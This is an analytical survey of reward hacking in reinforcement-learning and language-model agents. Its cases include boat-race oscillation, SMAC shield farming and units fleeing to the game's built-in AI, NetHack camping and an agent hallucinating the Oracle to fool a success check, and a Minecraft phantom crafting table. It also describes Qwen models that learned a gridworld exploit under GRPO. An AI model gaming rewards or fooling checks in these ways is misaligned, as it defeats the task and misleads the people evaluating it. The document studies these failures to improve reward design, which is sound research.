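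Leike and colleagues raise the objection that their test is unfair, because the agent can't know that stepping back and forth is the wrong way to earn points. They reply that designers of complex tasks will almost always leave errors in their reward functions, so agents ought to follow the intention behind the reward as well as the number. But an algorithm that receives only the number can't do this, and they agree that A2C and Rainbow aren't at fault. The boat race is therefore a test for methods that have another source of information about the designer's intention, such as human feedback.

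They trace the loophole to the reward not being potential-based. They are right, but replacing the reward with a potential that depends only on the boat's position would create a new problem. A lap ends where it began, so without discounting, its gains and losses would cancel and racing would earn nothing either. A better fix would keep the 3 points for entering an arrow tile and subtract 3 when the boat backs out of one. Moving back and forth would then lose 2 points every two steps, and a lap would still earn 4.

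### Language models on the same track

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds to text characters and gave them to four language models from 2025. Each prompt included the grid, the available moves and a short history of recent steps, but did not describe the goal or the rewards. In a separate test, they told one of the models to complete laps.

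Episodes were shortened to 50 steps, which halves the highest possible visible reward to 25. The hidden scores are consistent with one point per cell of net clockwise movement, for a maximum of 50.

| Model | Visible reward (at most 25) | Hidden score (at most 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
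| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking inferred from the grid that it should follow the arrows, and completed about six laps per episode. GPT-5-mini did worse. In one episode that Çağatan and Zhao examine, it fell into a two-cell loop after step 36. A few steps later, its written reasoning included a description of the oscillation, but it continued the loop. At a higher reasoning setting, its hidden score rose to 21.2, still less than half of Qwen3-235B-Thinking's.

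Çağatan and Zhao conclude that language models game the reward even without training on the task. The boat-race scores support a weaker claim. GPT-5-mini's loop earned much less visible reward than honest laps would have, and the two models at the bottom of the table lost points on both measures. An agent exploiting a reward should at least collect it. These models look mostly confused, which isn't surprising because nobody had told them how the scoring worked.

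The training experiments provide much better evidence. They used smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained them on the visible reward. The training algorithm, GRPO, has a model make several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both the visible reward and the hidden score. Afterwards, the two largest earned about 22 of a possible 25 points of visible reward, with a hidden score near zero. They were stepping on and off a single arrow tile, as A2C and Rainbow had done nine years earlier. The largest model's run ended before training had fully converged, but the smaller models settled on the same exploit.

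Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. They think a language model is competent enough to spot the nearest reward immediately, so it settles on that before trying a full lap. They tried adding an entropy bonus, a standard reward for varying its choices. A small bonus made no difference, and one ten times larger made the model's output nonsensical.

Their explanation can account for how the models found the exploit, but probably not for why they kept using it. If the original rewards still apply, as the scores suggest, a full lap earns no more than moving back and forth, so a model that tried a full lap would have earned no extra reward by switching.

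### Shields that grow back

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, designed to test whether agents can learn to cooperate. Each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings, while the game's built-in AI commands the enemy army. A battle ends when one side has no units left or when time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat for the agents.

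The goal in SMAC is to win as many battles as possible. By default, the agents share a dense reward for damaging and killing enemies, with a bonus for winning. SMAC also has a sparse setting that gives them +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

StarCraft II's Protoss units have a shield that attackers must wear down before they can reduce the unit's health. The shield grows back if nobody hits the unit for a while. SMAC's reward counted shield damage as well as health damage. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, let their shields recover, and then attack them again. His account is a recollection without reward totals or win rates, so it doesn't show how much reward the agents gained this way or how many battles they lost because of it.

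A later paper, *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), writes out the reward for a single step:

reward = (enemy health before − enemy health after) + 10 × (enemies killed) + 200 (if the battle is won)

*SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the benchmark, adds that shields count towards the damage and that SMAC rescales the reward so that an episode should total at most 20. It also notes that the total can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate.

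Whether the agents can exploit this depends on what happens when an enemy recovers. Suppose they remove 40 shield points from an enemy, wait for all 40 to come back, and do nothing else in the meantime. Before rescaling, one such cycle is worth:

| How the reward treats recovery | Reward per cycle |
|---|---|
| Subtracts it | 0 |
| Ignores it | 40 |
| Counts the size of the change, up or down | 80 |

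Taken literally, the formula above subtracts whatever the enemy recovers. Apart from a small effect of discounting, its damage term then works like potential-based shaping, with a potential that rises as the enemy army weakens, and the cycle of damage and recovery earns nothing. But *UneVEn* (2020) gives a version of the default reward that takes the absolute value of the combined change in enemy health, shields and deaths. *UneVEn* suggests that agents could therefore earn reward when enemy health rises. Under that version, the agents would earn 40 for the damage and another 40 for standing back while the shield recovered.

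The bonus for winning limits the exploit but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the last enemy has lost its 50 shield points and has 100 health left. Killing it at once earns 100 for the damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for the win, a total of 310 before rescaling. If the reward ignores recovery, the agents could instead wait for the shield to recover and strip it again for another 50 points. Repeating this indefinitely is worth more than the immediate kill if each cycle takes at most 14 steps with γ = 0.99, or at most 149 steps with γ = 0.999. The time limit prevents agents from doing this forever, but they can still do it for most of the battle and kill the enemy just before the end.

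Dharna and colleagues report that the SMAC team patched the exploit but don't explain how. The published descriptions of the reward don't show whether it was fixed, and the warning in *SMAClite* suggests that regeneration could still add to the total years later. Another remake of the battles, in *JaxMARL* (2023), gives Protoss units extra health instead of shields. This removes the shields that refill, though the change wasn't meant to fix the exploit.

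SMAC became a useful benchmark despite shield farming, partly because researchers compare agents by win rate rather than by reward. The win rate serves the same purpose as the hidden score in the boat race. In the 2019 results, QMIX, the strongest of three algorithms, had a median win rate of 100% when three Protoss units fought three others. By the time *SMACv2* (2022) introduced a harder successor, researchers were reporting near-perfect win rates on most of the original battles.

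The damage reward could also mislead agents when there was little to farm. In one battle, the agents' six units face 24 Zerglings, small units that attack in swarms and probably heal too slowly to matter (0.38 health points per second, according to *JaxMARL*). To win, the agents should first move to a narrow passage and block it, so that the swarm can't surround them. Agents trained with each of the three algorithms instead attacked from where they stood, because that earned reward immediately, and each algorithm's median win rate was 0%. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the failure to poor exploration, since none of the algorithms had a method for seeking out new situations.

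### Letting the game fight the battle

Jakob Foerster, another of SMAC's designers, told Dharna and colleagues about a different exploit, from the first experiments without reward shaping. The agents' rewards were rising, so the team thought training was working. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw units running out of the area where the agents controlled them. Once a unit left, StarCraft II's built-in AI, which fought better than the agents could, took it over.

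There was nothing to farm in these runs, since a team can win a battle only once. The agents were rewarded for winning, which was the stated goal. But the researchers wanted them to learn to control the units, and the reward was the same whoever controlled them. Dropping the shaped rewards prevented shield farming but not this exploit. Potential-based shaping wouldn't have helped either, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and that policy is to run away if the built-in AI wins more often than the agents can.

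The team fixed the problem by changing the game rather than the reward, so that the built-in AI could no longer step in at the boundary. The published benchmark also restricts the AI inside the battle area. Normally, an idle StarCraft II unit fights back without an order when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues gave the agents copies of the units with this response switched off, so that they attack only when an agent chooses to, and left the enemy's units unchanged. The instructions in WhiRL's *SMAC*, the benchmark's code repository, describe the same kind of unit for people who want to design new battles.

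## NetHack: staying on the early levels to collect points

In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, new monsters keep appearing, just as the targets kept reappearing in CoastRunners, where the boat circled a lagoon to hit them. Each kill adds to the score, so a player can keep earning points near the entrance while the food lasts.

To win, the player must fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom of a dungeon with about 50 levels, carry it back to the top, get through five very hard final levels and offer the Amulet to the character's god. Players call this ascension. If the character dies, the player starts again at the top of a newly generated dungeon.

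### Why winning can't be the reward

Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, turned the game into a test environment for reinforcement learning. They report that a typical expert win takes tens of thousands of turns and an average win takes hundreds of thousands. Even with γ = 0.99996, the highest discount factor in the Dota 2 experiments, a reward 100,000 steps away has a weight of 0.02. An untrained agent would never reach that reward anyway. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, lists the sparse reward among the reasons agents trained from scratch struggle with NetHack.

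Some of the best methods for Montezuma's Revenge return the agent to places it has already reached. Küttler and colleagues considered these methods unsuitable for NetHack because every game has a new dungeon. They expected agents to remain unable to win reliably for the foreseeable future, and recommended comparing them by in-game score in the meantime.

In their score task, the agent's reward at each step is the increase in that score, minus 0.001 if the action didn't advance the game's clock. The NetHack Wiki explains how the score adds up. Leaving out small extras, such as 10 points for identifying a potion by drinking it, a player who dies has

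score = 4 × (experience points from kills) + 50 × (deepest level − 1) + 1,000 × (levels beyond 20, up to 10 of them) + 0.9 × (gold gained)

A win usually doubles the total score. The depth terms count only the deepest level reached, so an agent can't earn points by going up and down the same stairs, but it can keep earning them by killing monsters.

Kills are also worth far more than depth in the part of the dungeon that most agents see. According to the game's code, reproduced in NetHack Wiki's *Source:NetHack 3.4.3/src/exper.c*, a character needs 1,280 experience points to reach experience level 8. Earning them all from kills adds 5,120 to the score, while walking down to dungeon level 8 adds 350.

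The lowest possible score for a win is 12,200, in a game where the Amulet is on level 45. All of it comes from the reward for depth (44 × 50 + 10,000). An agent that never left the top of the dungeon would match that score with 3,050 experience points, partway through experience level 9.

### The 2021 challenge

Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, describe a competition in which teams could submit either a trained agent or a hand-written program. It ran for 144 days and drew 631 submissions. The organisers rotated the starting character, so each entry had to play as weak characters, such as tourists, as well as strong ones, such as Valkyries. In the final phase, each team could enter three versions of its agent, and each version played 4,096 games.

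The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions (wins), then by median score, then by mean score. No entry came close to ascending, so median score decided the ranking. The organisers knew that score and progress can diverge, since some experts try to win with as few points as possible. But in a sample of 20,000 human wins the average score was 6.98 million, so a high score usually goes with good play.

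Hand-written programs took the top three places. The best, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry, RAPH. RAPH used a neural network only for fighting, and hand-written rules for exploring, eating and managing items. Kakao Brain's team trained its agents entirely by reinforcement learning, with separate agents and shaped rewards for five of the harder characters.

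About one in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored more than 30,000. That is over twice the minimum score for a winning game, but its best Valkyries typically reached only dungeon level 10.

Hambro and colleagues found that two of the four neural finalists, including RAPH, appeared to restrict themselves to the first dungeon level, apart from accidents such as falling through a hole. They describe this as intentional. RAPH's rules for moving around the dungeon were hand-written, so its designers probably chose to keep it on the first level, rather than the network learning to stay there. Some of this behaviour in the challenge therefore came from people optimising for a leaderboard.

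Camping protects weak characters from dangerous monsters, but the organisers thought it also made starvation more likely, because an agent that doesn't explore runs out of food. The death counts partly support this. Among the neural finalists, the two that camped starved to death in 416 and 721 games, out of at most 12,288 each, while the other two starved in 289 and 42. But the hand-written finalists starved in 467 to 808 games, so starvation had other causes too.

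### When camping pays

Whether to go downstairs depends on how many points the agent can still earn where it is. Suppose safe kills bring r points per turn and the agent has T turns left. One level down, kills bring r′ points per turn, but the agent survives the move only with probability p, and otherwise dies soon after arriving. The two choices are then worth

staying: r × T

descending: 50 + p × r′ × T

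Descending is better if p is above (rT − 50)/(r′T). As an invented example, suppose a monster worth 20 points turns up every 100 turns, so r is 0.2. The agent then needs these chances of survival to make descending worthwhile:

| Turns left | Points from staying | Kills below pay the same | Kills below pay 50% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | any chance | any chance |
| 1,000 | 200 | 75% | 50% |
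| 5,000 | 1,000 | 95% | 63% |

The longer the agent can keep killing safely, the less the 50 points matter and the more it has to lose by dying. The risk also adds up over several levels, so an agent with a 90% chance of surviving each new level has only a 39% chance of surviving nine.

According to TECFA's *xp value*, a table for an older version of NetHack, the maximum difficulty of new monsters is the average of the dungeon level and the character's experience level. A character at experience level 1 therefore meets new monsters of difficulty 1 at most on dungeon level 1, and 5 at most on dungeon level 9. The limit also rises to 5 if the character stays on dungeon level 1 until it reaches experience level 9. Harder monsters generally give more experience, so the points from staying there can grow as the character gains levels.

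Ranking by the median makes camping even more attractive. Suppose camping reliably earns 400 points, while descending earns 2,000 in 40% of games and 100 in the rest. Descending has the higher mean, 860, but its median is only 100. A team also gains little by continuing a game once the score is well above its median. Some entries quit once they reached a certain score, which saved computing time, and 46% of RAPH's games ended with the agent quitting.

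Spending some time on the early levels can still be good play, because a character that has gained experience there is more likely to survive further down, which raises p. Even outright farming can help a player win. Küttler and colleagues describe how BotHack, an earlier hand-written program, strengthened its character by producing and killing large numbers of black puddings, which made the late fights considerably easier. The game's developers later removed the trick. Unlike BotHack, the campers in the challenge never used their strength to go deeper.

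### Agents that ran downstairs

Tim Rocktäschel, one of the environment's creators, saw trained agents descend quickly instead of staying on the early levels. In TWIML AI's *Dungeons, Dragons, and Deep Reinforcement Learning with Tim Rocktäschel*, a write-up of a podcast interview, he says that agents rewarded for kills and depth went "completely berserk". They attacked everything in their path and rushed down the stairs without trying to get stronger first.

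The same calculation can produce this behavior if the agent is short-sighted. With 100 turns left, staying is worth 20 points and the next level is worth 50, so the agent should descend even if it is certain to die there. In the example, this holds whenever fewer than 250 turns remain. A low discount factor has much the same effect as having few turns left.

The discount factor may be only part of the explanation. In one set of experiments, Küttler and colleagues used γ = 0.999 for the game's own reward, an effective horizon of about 1,000 steps. Rocktäschel's agents may not have learned how to get stronger, which takes a long series of good decisions before it helps.

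The researchers also compressed large rewards to keep training stable, replacing each reward r with tanh(r/100). A 20-point kill then counts as 0.20 and a new level as 0.46, so their ratio hardly changes. But a level beyond the 20th, worth 1,050 points, counts as 1, about the same as five 20-point kills. An agent that got that deep would have received very little of the game's extra reward for depth.

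The published results fit Rocktäschel's account better than the idea that agents stay on the early levels to collect points. Monks trained on the score reached dungeon level 5.4 on average, with a score of 748 but an experience level of only 3.2. Monks trained to discover new tiles, at 1 point per tile, reached level 5.3 with half the score. They fought less, which kept their experience level low and the monsters weaker. Human players sometimes delay gaining levels for this reason.

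Rocktäschel then rewarded exploration, finding items and encountering new things. According to TWIML AI, the agents went deeper, found secret doors, avoided difficult monsters and ate to keep up their strength, but the write-up gives no figures. In the 2020 experiments, however, a novelty bonus alone produced no significant progress through the dungeon. Adding the bonus to the score raised the monks' average from 748 to 780 without taking them any deeper. It raised the tourists' average much more, from 11 to 219.

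### Measuring progress without the score

Hambro and colleagues concluded that many teams had sacrificed progress into the dungeon for higher scores. They suggested that future contests might count achievements along the way instead of points, as some tournaments for human players do. But agents can fake achievements too, and Dharna and colleagues describe one that did so by seeking out hallucinations.

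*diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) still measured performance by raw score, which it described as reflecting meaningful progress. *BALROG* introduced an alternative based on records of human games. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses this alternative as its main measure of progress in NetHack and explains that it converts the dungeon level and experience level an agent reaches into the chance that a human player who got that far went on to win. A character at dungeon level 1 and experience level 1 has 0% progress, and one that wins the game by ascending has 100%.

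This measure still gives a camper some credit because it counts experience level. But up to level 10, each new experience level takes twice as many experience points as the last, so a camper's progress slows even if its score keeps rising steadily. Another option would be to cap the reward for gaining strength, as researchers later did in Pokémon Red.

### The best agents in 2026

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) reports the deepest dungeon level alongside the score. Language models played ten games at a time and revised their own notes, strategies and software tools before the next ten, with their weights unchanged. Over 40 rounds, Claude Opus 5.5's mean score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000, Claude Opus 5's rose from about 1,500 to 1,900, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from about 570 to 420.

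A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, won the game on 21 September 2026, ascending as a dwarven Valkyrie after 37,140 turns (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). It was the model's third attempt and the first recorded ascension by a language-model agent. Astra wrote its own interface to the game without any code from Kenny, who had believed in January that such a win would need a carefully hand-built one.

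*Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reports that the software-testing company Antithesis's search system finds a winning sequence of play within five minutes for nearly 80% of seeds, the numbers from which NetHack generates its dungeons and dice rolls. The median time for the seeds it solves is under two minutes. Küttler and colleagues had doubted that search methods like those used on Montezuma's Revenge would suit a game that is different every time, but this system is fast enough to search each new game from scratch.

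Ryan and colleagues describe earlier wins by bots and AI agents, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that relied on lucky seeds and easier characters. In 2020, Küttler and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which they would consider NetHack solved when a trained agent can ascend ten times in a row with random characters in dungeons it has never seen, without reloading a saved game. Astra's single win in three attempts falls short. Even if reloading were allowed, a system that succeeds on 80% of seeds would have about an 11% chance of winning ten in a row.

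## Minecraft and NetHack: rewards paid for things that did not happen

The agents that camped near NetHack's entrance killed the monsters they earned points for, but two other agents earned rewards for events that never happened. A Minecraft agent got the reward for making a crafting table it couldn't use, and a NetHack agent got the reward for finding a character it had only hallucinated.

### From a log to a diamond pickaxe

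Minecraft is a game about gathering materials and building things in a world of blocks. It has no fixed goal, so researchers have to choose one. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained an agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world, which usually takes skilled players more than 20 minutes.

The diamond pickaxe comes at the end of a long chain of items. The player hits a tree to get logs, turns the logs into planks, and turns the planks into sticks and a crafting table. At the table, the player makes a wooden pickaxe, which is needed to mine cobblestone. The player uses the cobblestone to make a stone pickaxe for mining iron ore and a furnace for smelting the ore into ingots. With the ingots, the player makes an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. Three diamonds and two sticks make the diamond pickaxe.

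The agent played with a mouse and keyboard, choosing 20 actions per second. Even when it faced a tree, it needed 60 attack actions in a row to get one log. If each action had a 50% chance of being an attack, the chance of 60 in a row would be one in 2⁶⁰, about one in a billion billion.

A reward for the diamond pickaxe alone would therefore have been useless. Baker and colleagues worked backwards from the pickaxe, estimated how many of each item a player would collect on the way, and rewarded the agent for each item up to that number. They added coal and torches because players find them useful.

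| Item | Number rewarded | Reward for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
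| Diamond | no limit | 8/3 | 8 for three |
| Diamond pickaxe | no limit | 8 | 8 for one |

An agent that collected everything on the list and made one diamond pickaxe would earn a reward of 40. The limits prevent it from farming easily obtained items such as planks. Dividing the reward among items needed in bulk also keeps 20 planks from being worth more than the one crafting table.

Even so, the rewards could mislead the agent. Once it has made a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down, but this leaves the crafting table on the surface, where the agent can't use it to make a stone pickaxe.

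### Two starting models

OpenAI's agent first learned by imitating people. The researchers recorded people playing Minecraft and used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a model that infers a player's key presses and mouse movements from video. They used this model to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a second model, called the foundation model, to imitate the players.

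They also made an early-game model by fine-tuning the foundation model on videos of players starting a new world. They then trained agents from both models on the item rewards, using a variant of PPO with a penalty for moving too far from the imitated behaviour. Without the penalty, an agent that started from the early-game model learned to get only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

| Starting point | Reward reached | What the agent learned |
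|---|---|---|
| Random policy | almost none | occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves |
| Foundation model | about 13 | reached iron ore and furnaces, but not ingots |
| Early-game model | about 25 | reached the diamond pickaxe |

The agent that started from the early-game model made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People given the same goal did these in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes. Each agent's results come from a single training run because the experiments were expensive.

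### The recipe-book glitch

The 2022 paper does not mention a glitch. Dharna and colleagues published the story in 2026, in their collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour.

Minecraft has a recipe book, a menu where the player can click on an item to have the game lay out its ingredients in the crafting grid. If the player clicks on a crafting table and closes the inventory before the ingredients reach the grid, a crafting table can appear in the inventory anyway. The game doesn't count this as crafting or use up any planks, but OpenAI's reward function still gave the agent a reward of 1 for obtaining a crafting table. The agent could not place or use this table, so it could not make a wooden pickaxe.

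The fault may have been in Minecraft itself rather than in OpenAI's software. *You can duplicate items and create "ghost" items*, a player's report on the bug tracker of the game's developer, Mojang, describes something similar in a test version of the game. The player got duplicated items and "ghost items" by clicking back and forth between the recipes for planks and a crafting table. Mojang closed the report as a duplicate without confirming it, and the player's clicks differed from the agent's, so it may not be the same bug.

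According to Dharna and colleagues, an agent that started from the foundation model learned to use the glitch, while one that started from the early-game model did not. The OpenAI researchers hypothesized that phantom crafting was the main reason the first agent failed to progress. They thought the early-game model avoided the problem because it had better learned how players gather materials and make basic tools.

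Some of the 2022 measurements fit this explanation. Before any training on rewards, the foundation model made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the people OpenAI hired. The early-game model made 2.5 times as many tables as the foundation model and about six times as many planks. At these rates, the foundation model would make about 3 tables per 100 ten-minute episodes, and the early-game model about 8. An agent that makes real tables less often is more likely to find the glitch first. The rates come from a larger version of the model than the one OpenAI trained on the rewards, so they are only a rough guide.

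### Why real crafting earns more

Phantom crafting earns less than playing properly, unlike the exploit in CoastRunners, where the boat earned more by circling in the lagoon than it could have by finishing the race. An agent with only a phantom table can get at most 4 points for logs, planks, sticks and the table, and perhaps 2 more if the glitch also works for torches. With a real table, it can go on to earn the rest of the 40 points.

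Discounting doesn't change this. OpenAI used γ = 0.999, which gives an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds of play. But skilled players typically have a crafting table after about 970 actions and a wooden tool after about 1,390, a gap of 420. The wooden pickaxe's reward of 1 is therefore worth 0.999⁴²⁰, or about 0.66, when the agent gets the table. This makes a real table worth at least 1.66, compared with 1 for a phantom one. Real crafting would still be worth slightly more if it took 500 actions longer than the glitch.

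The agent was therefore stuck well short of the best policy under its own reward function. The limit of one rewarded table probably made it harder to escape. Once the agent has collected that reward for a table it did not actually make, making a real one earns nothing more until it also makes the wooden pickaxe. If it has never made the pickaxe, it has no experience of a real table leading to more reward.

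Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that already knows how to reach the later items would abandon the glitch if it rediscovered it, because using the glitch lowers the total reward. This might not hold for every item. Each diamond pickaxe earns a reward of 8, with no limit on how many are rewarded, so an agent that could make phantom ones would have good reason to keep making them. Neither account reports that this happened.

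### Two accounts that don't quite match

Dharna and colleagues write that the agent trained from the foundation model failed to learn even the prerequisites for making a pickaxe. But the 2022 paper reports that this agent mined iron ore and made furnaces, which it could not have done without a crafting table. The agent's reward of about 13 supports the 2022 paper, because the wood and stone items are worth 8 in total and the iron ore is worth 4, which makes 12 before any coal or torches.

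The glitch may have appeared in a different training run from the published one, or the later account may mean the iron pickaxe, since the agent never got the ingots it needed for one. A phantom furnace would also fit the published result, because the agent would earn the furnace's reward but be unable to smelt anything, though this is speculation. Baker and colleagues have a simpler explanation. They say the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt iron for the agent to learn it by trial and error.

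The claim that the glitch existed and the agent used it is fairly credible, since it comes from the researchers involved. How much the glitch held the agent back is much less certain. Neither account describes a run with the glitch removed, which would be the obvious test.

### A language model's idea of progress

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) wanted to avoid writing shaped bonuses for NetHack by hand, so *Motif* used a language model's judgements to create a reward that guided exploration of the dungeon.

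NetHack displays a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" The researchers collected these messages from games played by earlier agents. They showed Llama 2, a language model from Meta, pairs of messages and asked which was the better sign of progress, with the option of choosing neither. They then trained a small neural network to give each message a score r that reproduces these choices. The network's probability of preferring message a to message b is

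P(a over b) = eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᵇ⁾)

For example, if a scores one point higher than b, this probability is 73%. During training, the agent gets its guiding reward from the small network, and the language model is no longer used.

To prevent farming, the researchers also set the lower half of the scores to zero and divided each remaining score by the cube of the number of times its message had appeared in the episode. A message's second appearance therefore earns an eighth of the first reward, and repeating it throughout an episode earns at most about 1.2 times the first reward in total. When the researchers removed this division, the agent got caught in endless loops, trying to interact with weapons and armour that its available actions didn't let it use.

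Agents trained only on the guiding reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. They killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and lived longer, while the score-trained agents hurried downstairs. The score-trained agents also killed the pet that accompanies the player in 99.4% of games, because this earns points and stops the pet from taking later kills. The guided agents killed it in 33.4% of games.

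### The hallucinated Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues also tested their method on the Oracle task, in which the agent has to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. The task's own reward is 50 for finding the Oracle and nothing before that. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

The guided agent succeeded in about 30% of games according to the 2023 paper, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues. Either rate would have been a breakthrough, but when the researchers examined the agent's play, they found that it almost never left the first level.

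Instead of finding the Oracle, the agent stayed alive for thousands of turns until it came across a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations. It killed the mold and ate it at once. In NetHack, a hallucinating character sees monsters as random other creatures. The agent then went up to a monster and left it alone, even if it attacked. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster would eventually look like the Oracle. The task then counted as complete, because the success check tested only what the neighbouring character appeared to be.

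Leaving the monster alone makes sense because each turn beside it is another chance to see the Oracle. Suppose, for illustration, that the monster takes on one of 300 equally likely appearances each turn, including the Oracle's. The chance of seeing the Oracle at least once is 28% over 100 turns and 63% over 300 turns. If the agent killed the monster, it would get no more chances until it found another.

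### The guide and the faulty check

The agent trained on a weighted sum of two rewards:

total reward = 0.1 × guiding reward + 10 × task reward

Finding the Oracle therefore adds 500 to the total, while a message with a guiding reward of 1 adds 0.1. The agent would need 5,000 such messages to match one success. The exploit's high return came from the task reward and its faulty check, and the guiding reward helped the agent discover the exploit.

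It probably helped by rewarding the agent for fighting and gaining experience, which kept the agent alive long enough to meet a yellow mold, and by giving some of its highest scores to two prompts about whether to eat a corpse. The researchers had also changed the environment to make eating easier, which may have contributed. But agents trained on the Oracle reward without this guidance never found the exploit.

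The guidance also affected which solution the agent learned. When the researchers reworded their instructions to Llama 2 without changing the meaning much, the resulting agent went down the dungeon and found the real Oracle. They then went back to the original wording but counted success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. With the same guiding reward, the agent could still complete the task, though less often than before.

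Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can each lead to acceptable behaviour alone but to a bad result when combined. The term describes what they saw but understates the flaw in the Oracle reward, whose check was faulty from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone behaved acceptably only because they weren't good enough to exploit it, and any method that made them more capable could have exposed the fault. Dharna and colleagues draw a similar lesson, that researchers shouldn't assume an environment is free of exploits because earlier agents found none.

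Potential-based shaping wouldn't have solved the problem either, because the agent earned the task's own reward by hallucinating.

### Skipping a step by fooling the check

In both games, the agent skipped a required step because something else could trigger the program meant to detect that step. OpenAI's program checked the inventory for a crafting table, but a phantom table also triggered it. In NetHack, a monster disguised as the Oracle triggered the program because it only checked whether something beside the agent looked like the Oracle. Agents can also skip required events when the detection program has no such fault, as later happened in Pokémon Red.

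Better information was available in both cases. Minecraft did not count the phantom table as a crafting event, so a reward based on those events would have excluded it. NetHack shows on screen when the character is hallucinating, and the repaired check used that status. But the designers would have had to know about the glitch or anticipate hallucination, and both are easy to overlook in games with so many items and rules.

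The false success had different consequences because the skipped step came at a different point in each task. In Minecraft, a crafting table is only a means to other items, so an agent without a real one can't make a pickaxe, and the agent's low reward gives researchers a reason to investigate. In NetHack, finding the Oracle was the end of the task, so the agent received the full reward even though the Oracle wasn't real, and the success rate didn't reveal the problem.

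## Pokémon Red, 2023: watching the flowers instead of exploring

Klissarov and colleagues rewarded their NetHack agent for game messages but cut the reward each time a message reappeared. Peter Whidden, a software engineer, used a stricter rule for Pokémon Red, rewarding his agent only the first time it saw a screen. The agent still collected rewards without exploring, because a few moving objects near the start of the game kept producing new screens.

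In Pokémon Red (1996), the player walks from town to town, catches creatures called Pokémon, trains them by fighting and challenges a series of gym leaders. Whidden presented his project in a 33-minute video, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The video had passed 7.5 million views by the time *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) built on his work.

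The agent pressed buttons in an emulator and saw the screen, as a human player would. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, each training game covered two hours of play, which the emulator ran in about six minutes, and Whidden ran 40 games at once. That is 800 hours of play per real hour, so the 50,000 hours in the headlines would take less than three days at full speed.

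### How the screen bonus worked

Whidden's first reward function was a novelty bonus. At each step, the program shrank the current screen to a small image and searched a list of stored images for the closest match, known as the nearest neighbour. If even the closest match differed from the current image by more than a set threshold, the agent earned a reward and the program added the image to the list. Otherwise the agent earned nothing:

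reward = 1 if (distance to the nearest stored image) > threshold, otherwise 0

The threshold is there because two views of the same place are rarely identical. Without it, a single changed pixel would make a screen count as new.

A designer can add a bonus like this with almost no knowledge of the game, without listing the towns, finding the exits or deciding which events matter. OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning with Prediction-Based Rewards* argues for generic rewards because an agent could use the same one to gain basic skills in many environments.

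At first the bonus worked well, and the agent quickly left the starting room and went outdoors. It then stayed in one part of the starting town, with animated water, flowers and people walking around. Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that these moving elements together produced a steady stream of rewards, which were much easier to collect than those in the next town.

Each animation soon repeats, but together they produce many more distinct screens. Suppose the water and flowers together cycle through 8 pictures, and two people each wander over 12 squares of their own. An agent standing still could see 8 different screens from the water and flowers alone, and 8 × 12 × 12 = 1,152 with the two people included. If the threshold is low enough for each of these screens to count as new, the agent can earn 1,152 rewards without taking a step.

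### What a higher threshold gives up

Whidden raised the threshold until the animations no longer counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. But the reward depends only on how much of the picture has changed, so raising the threshold also removes rewards for progress that changes the picture very little.

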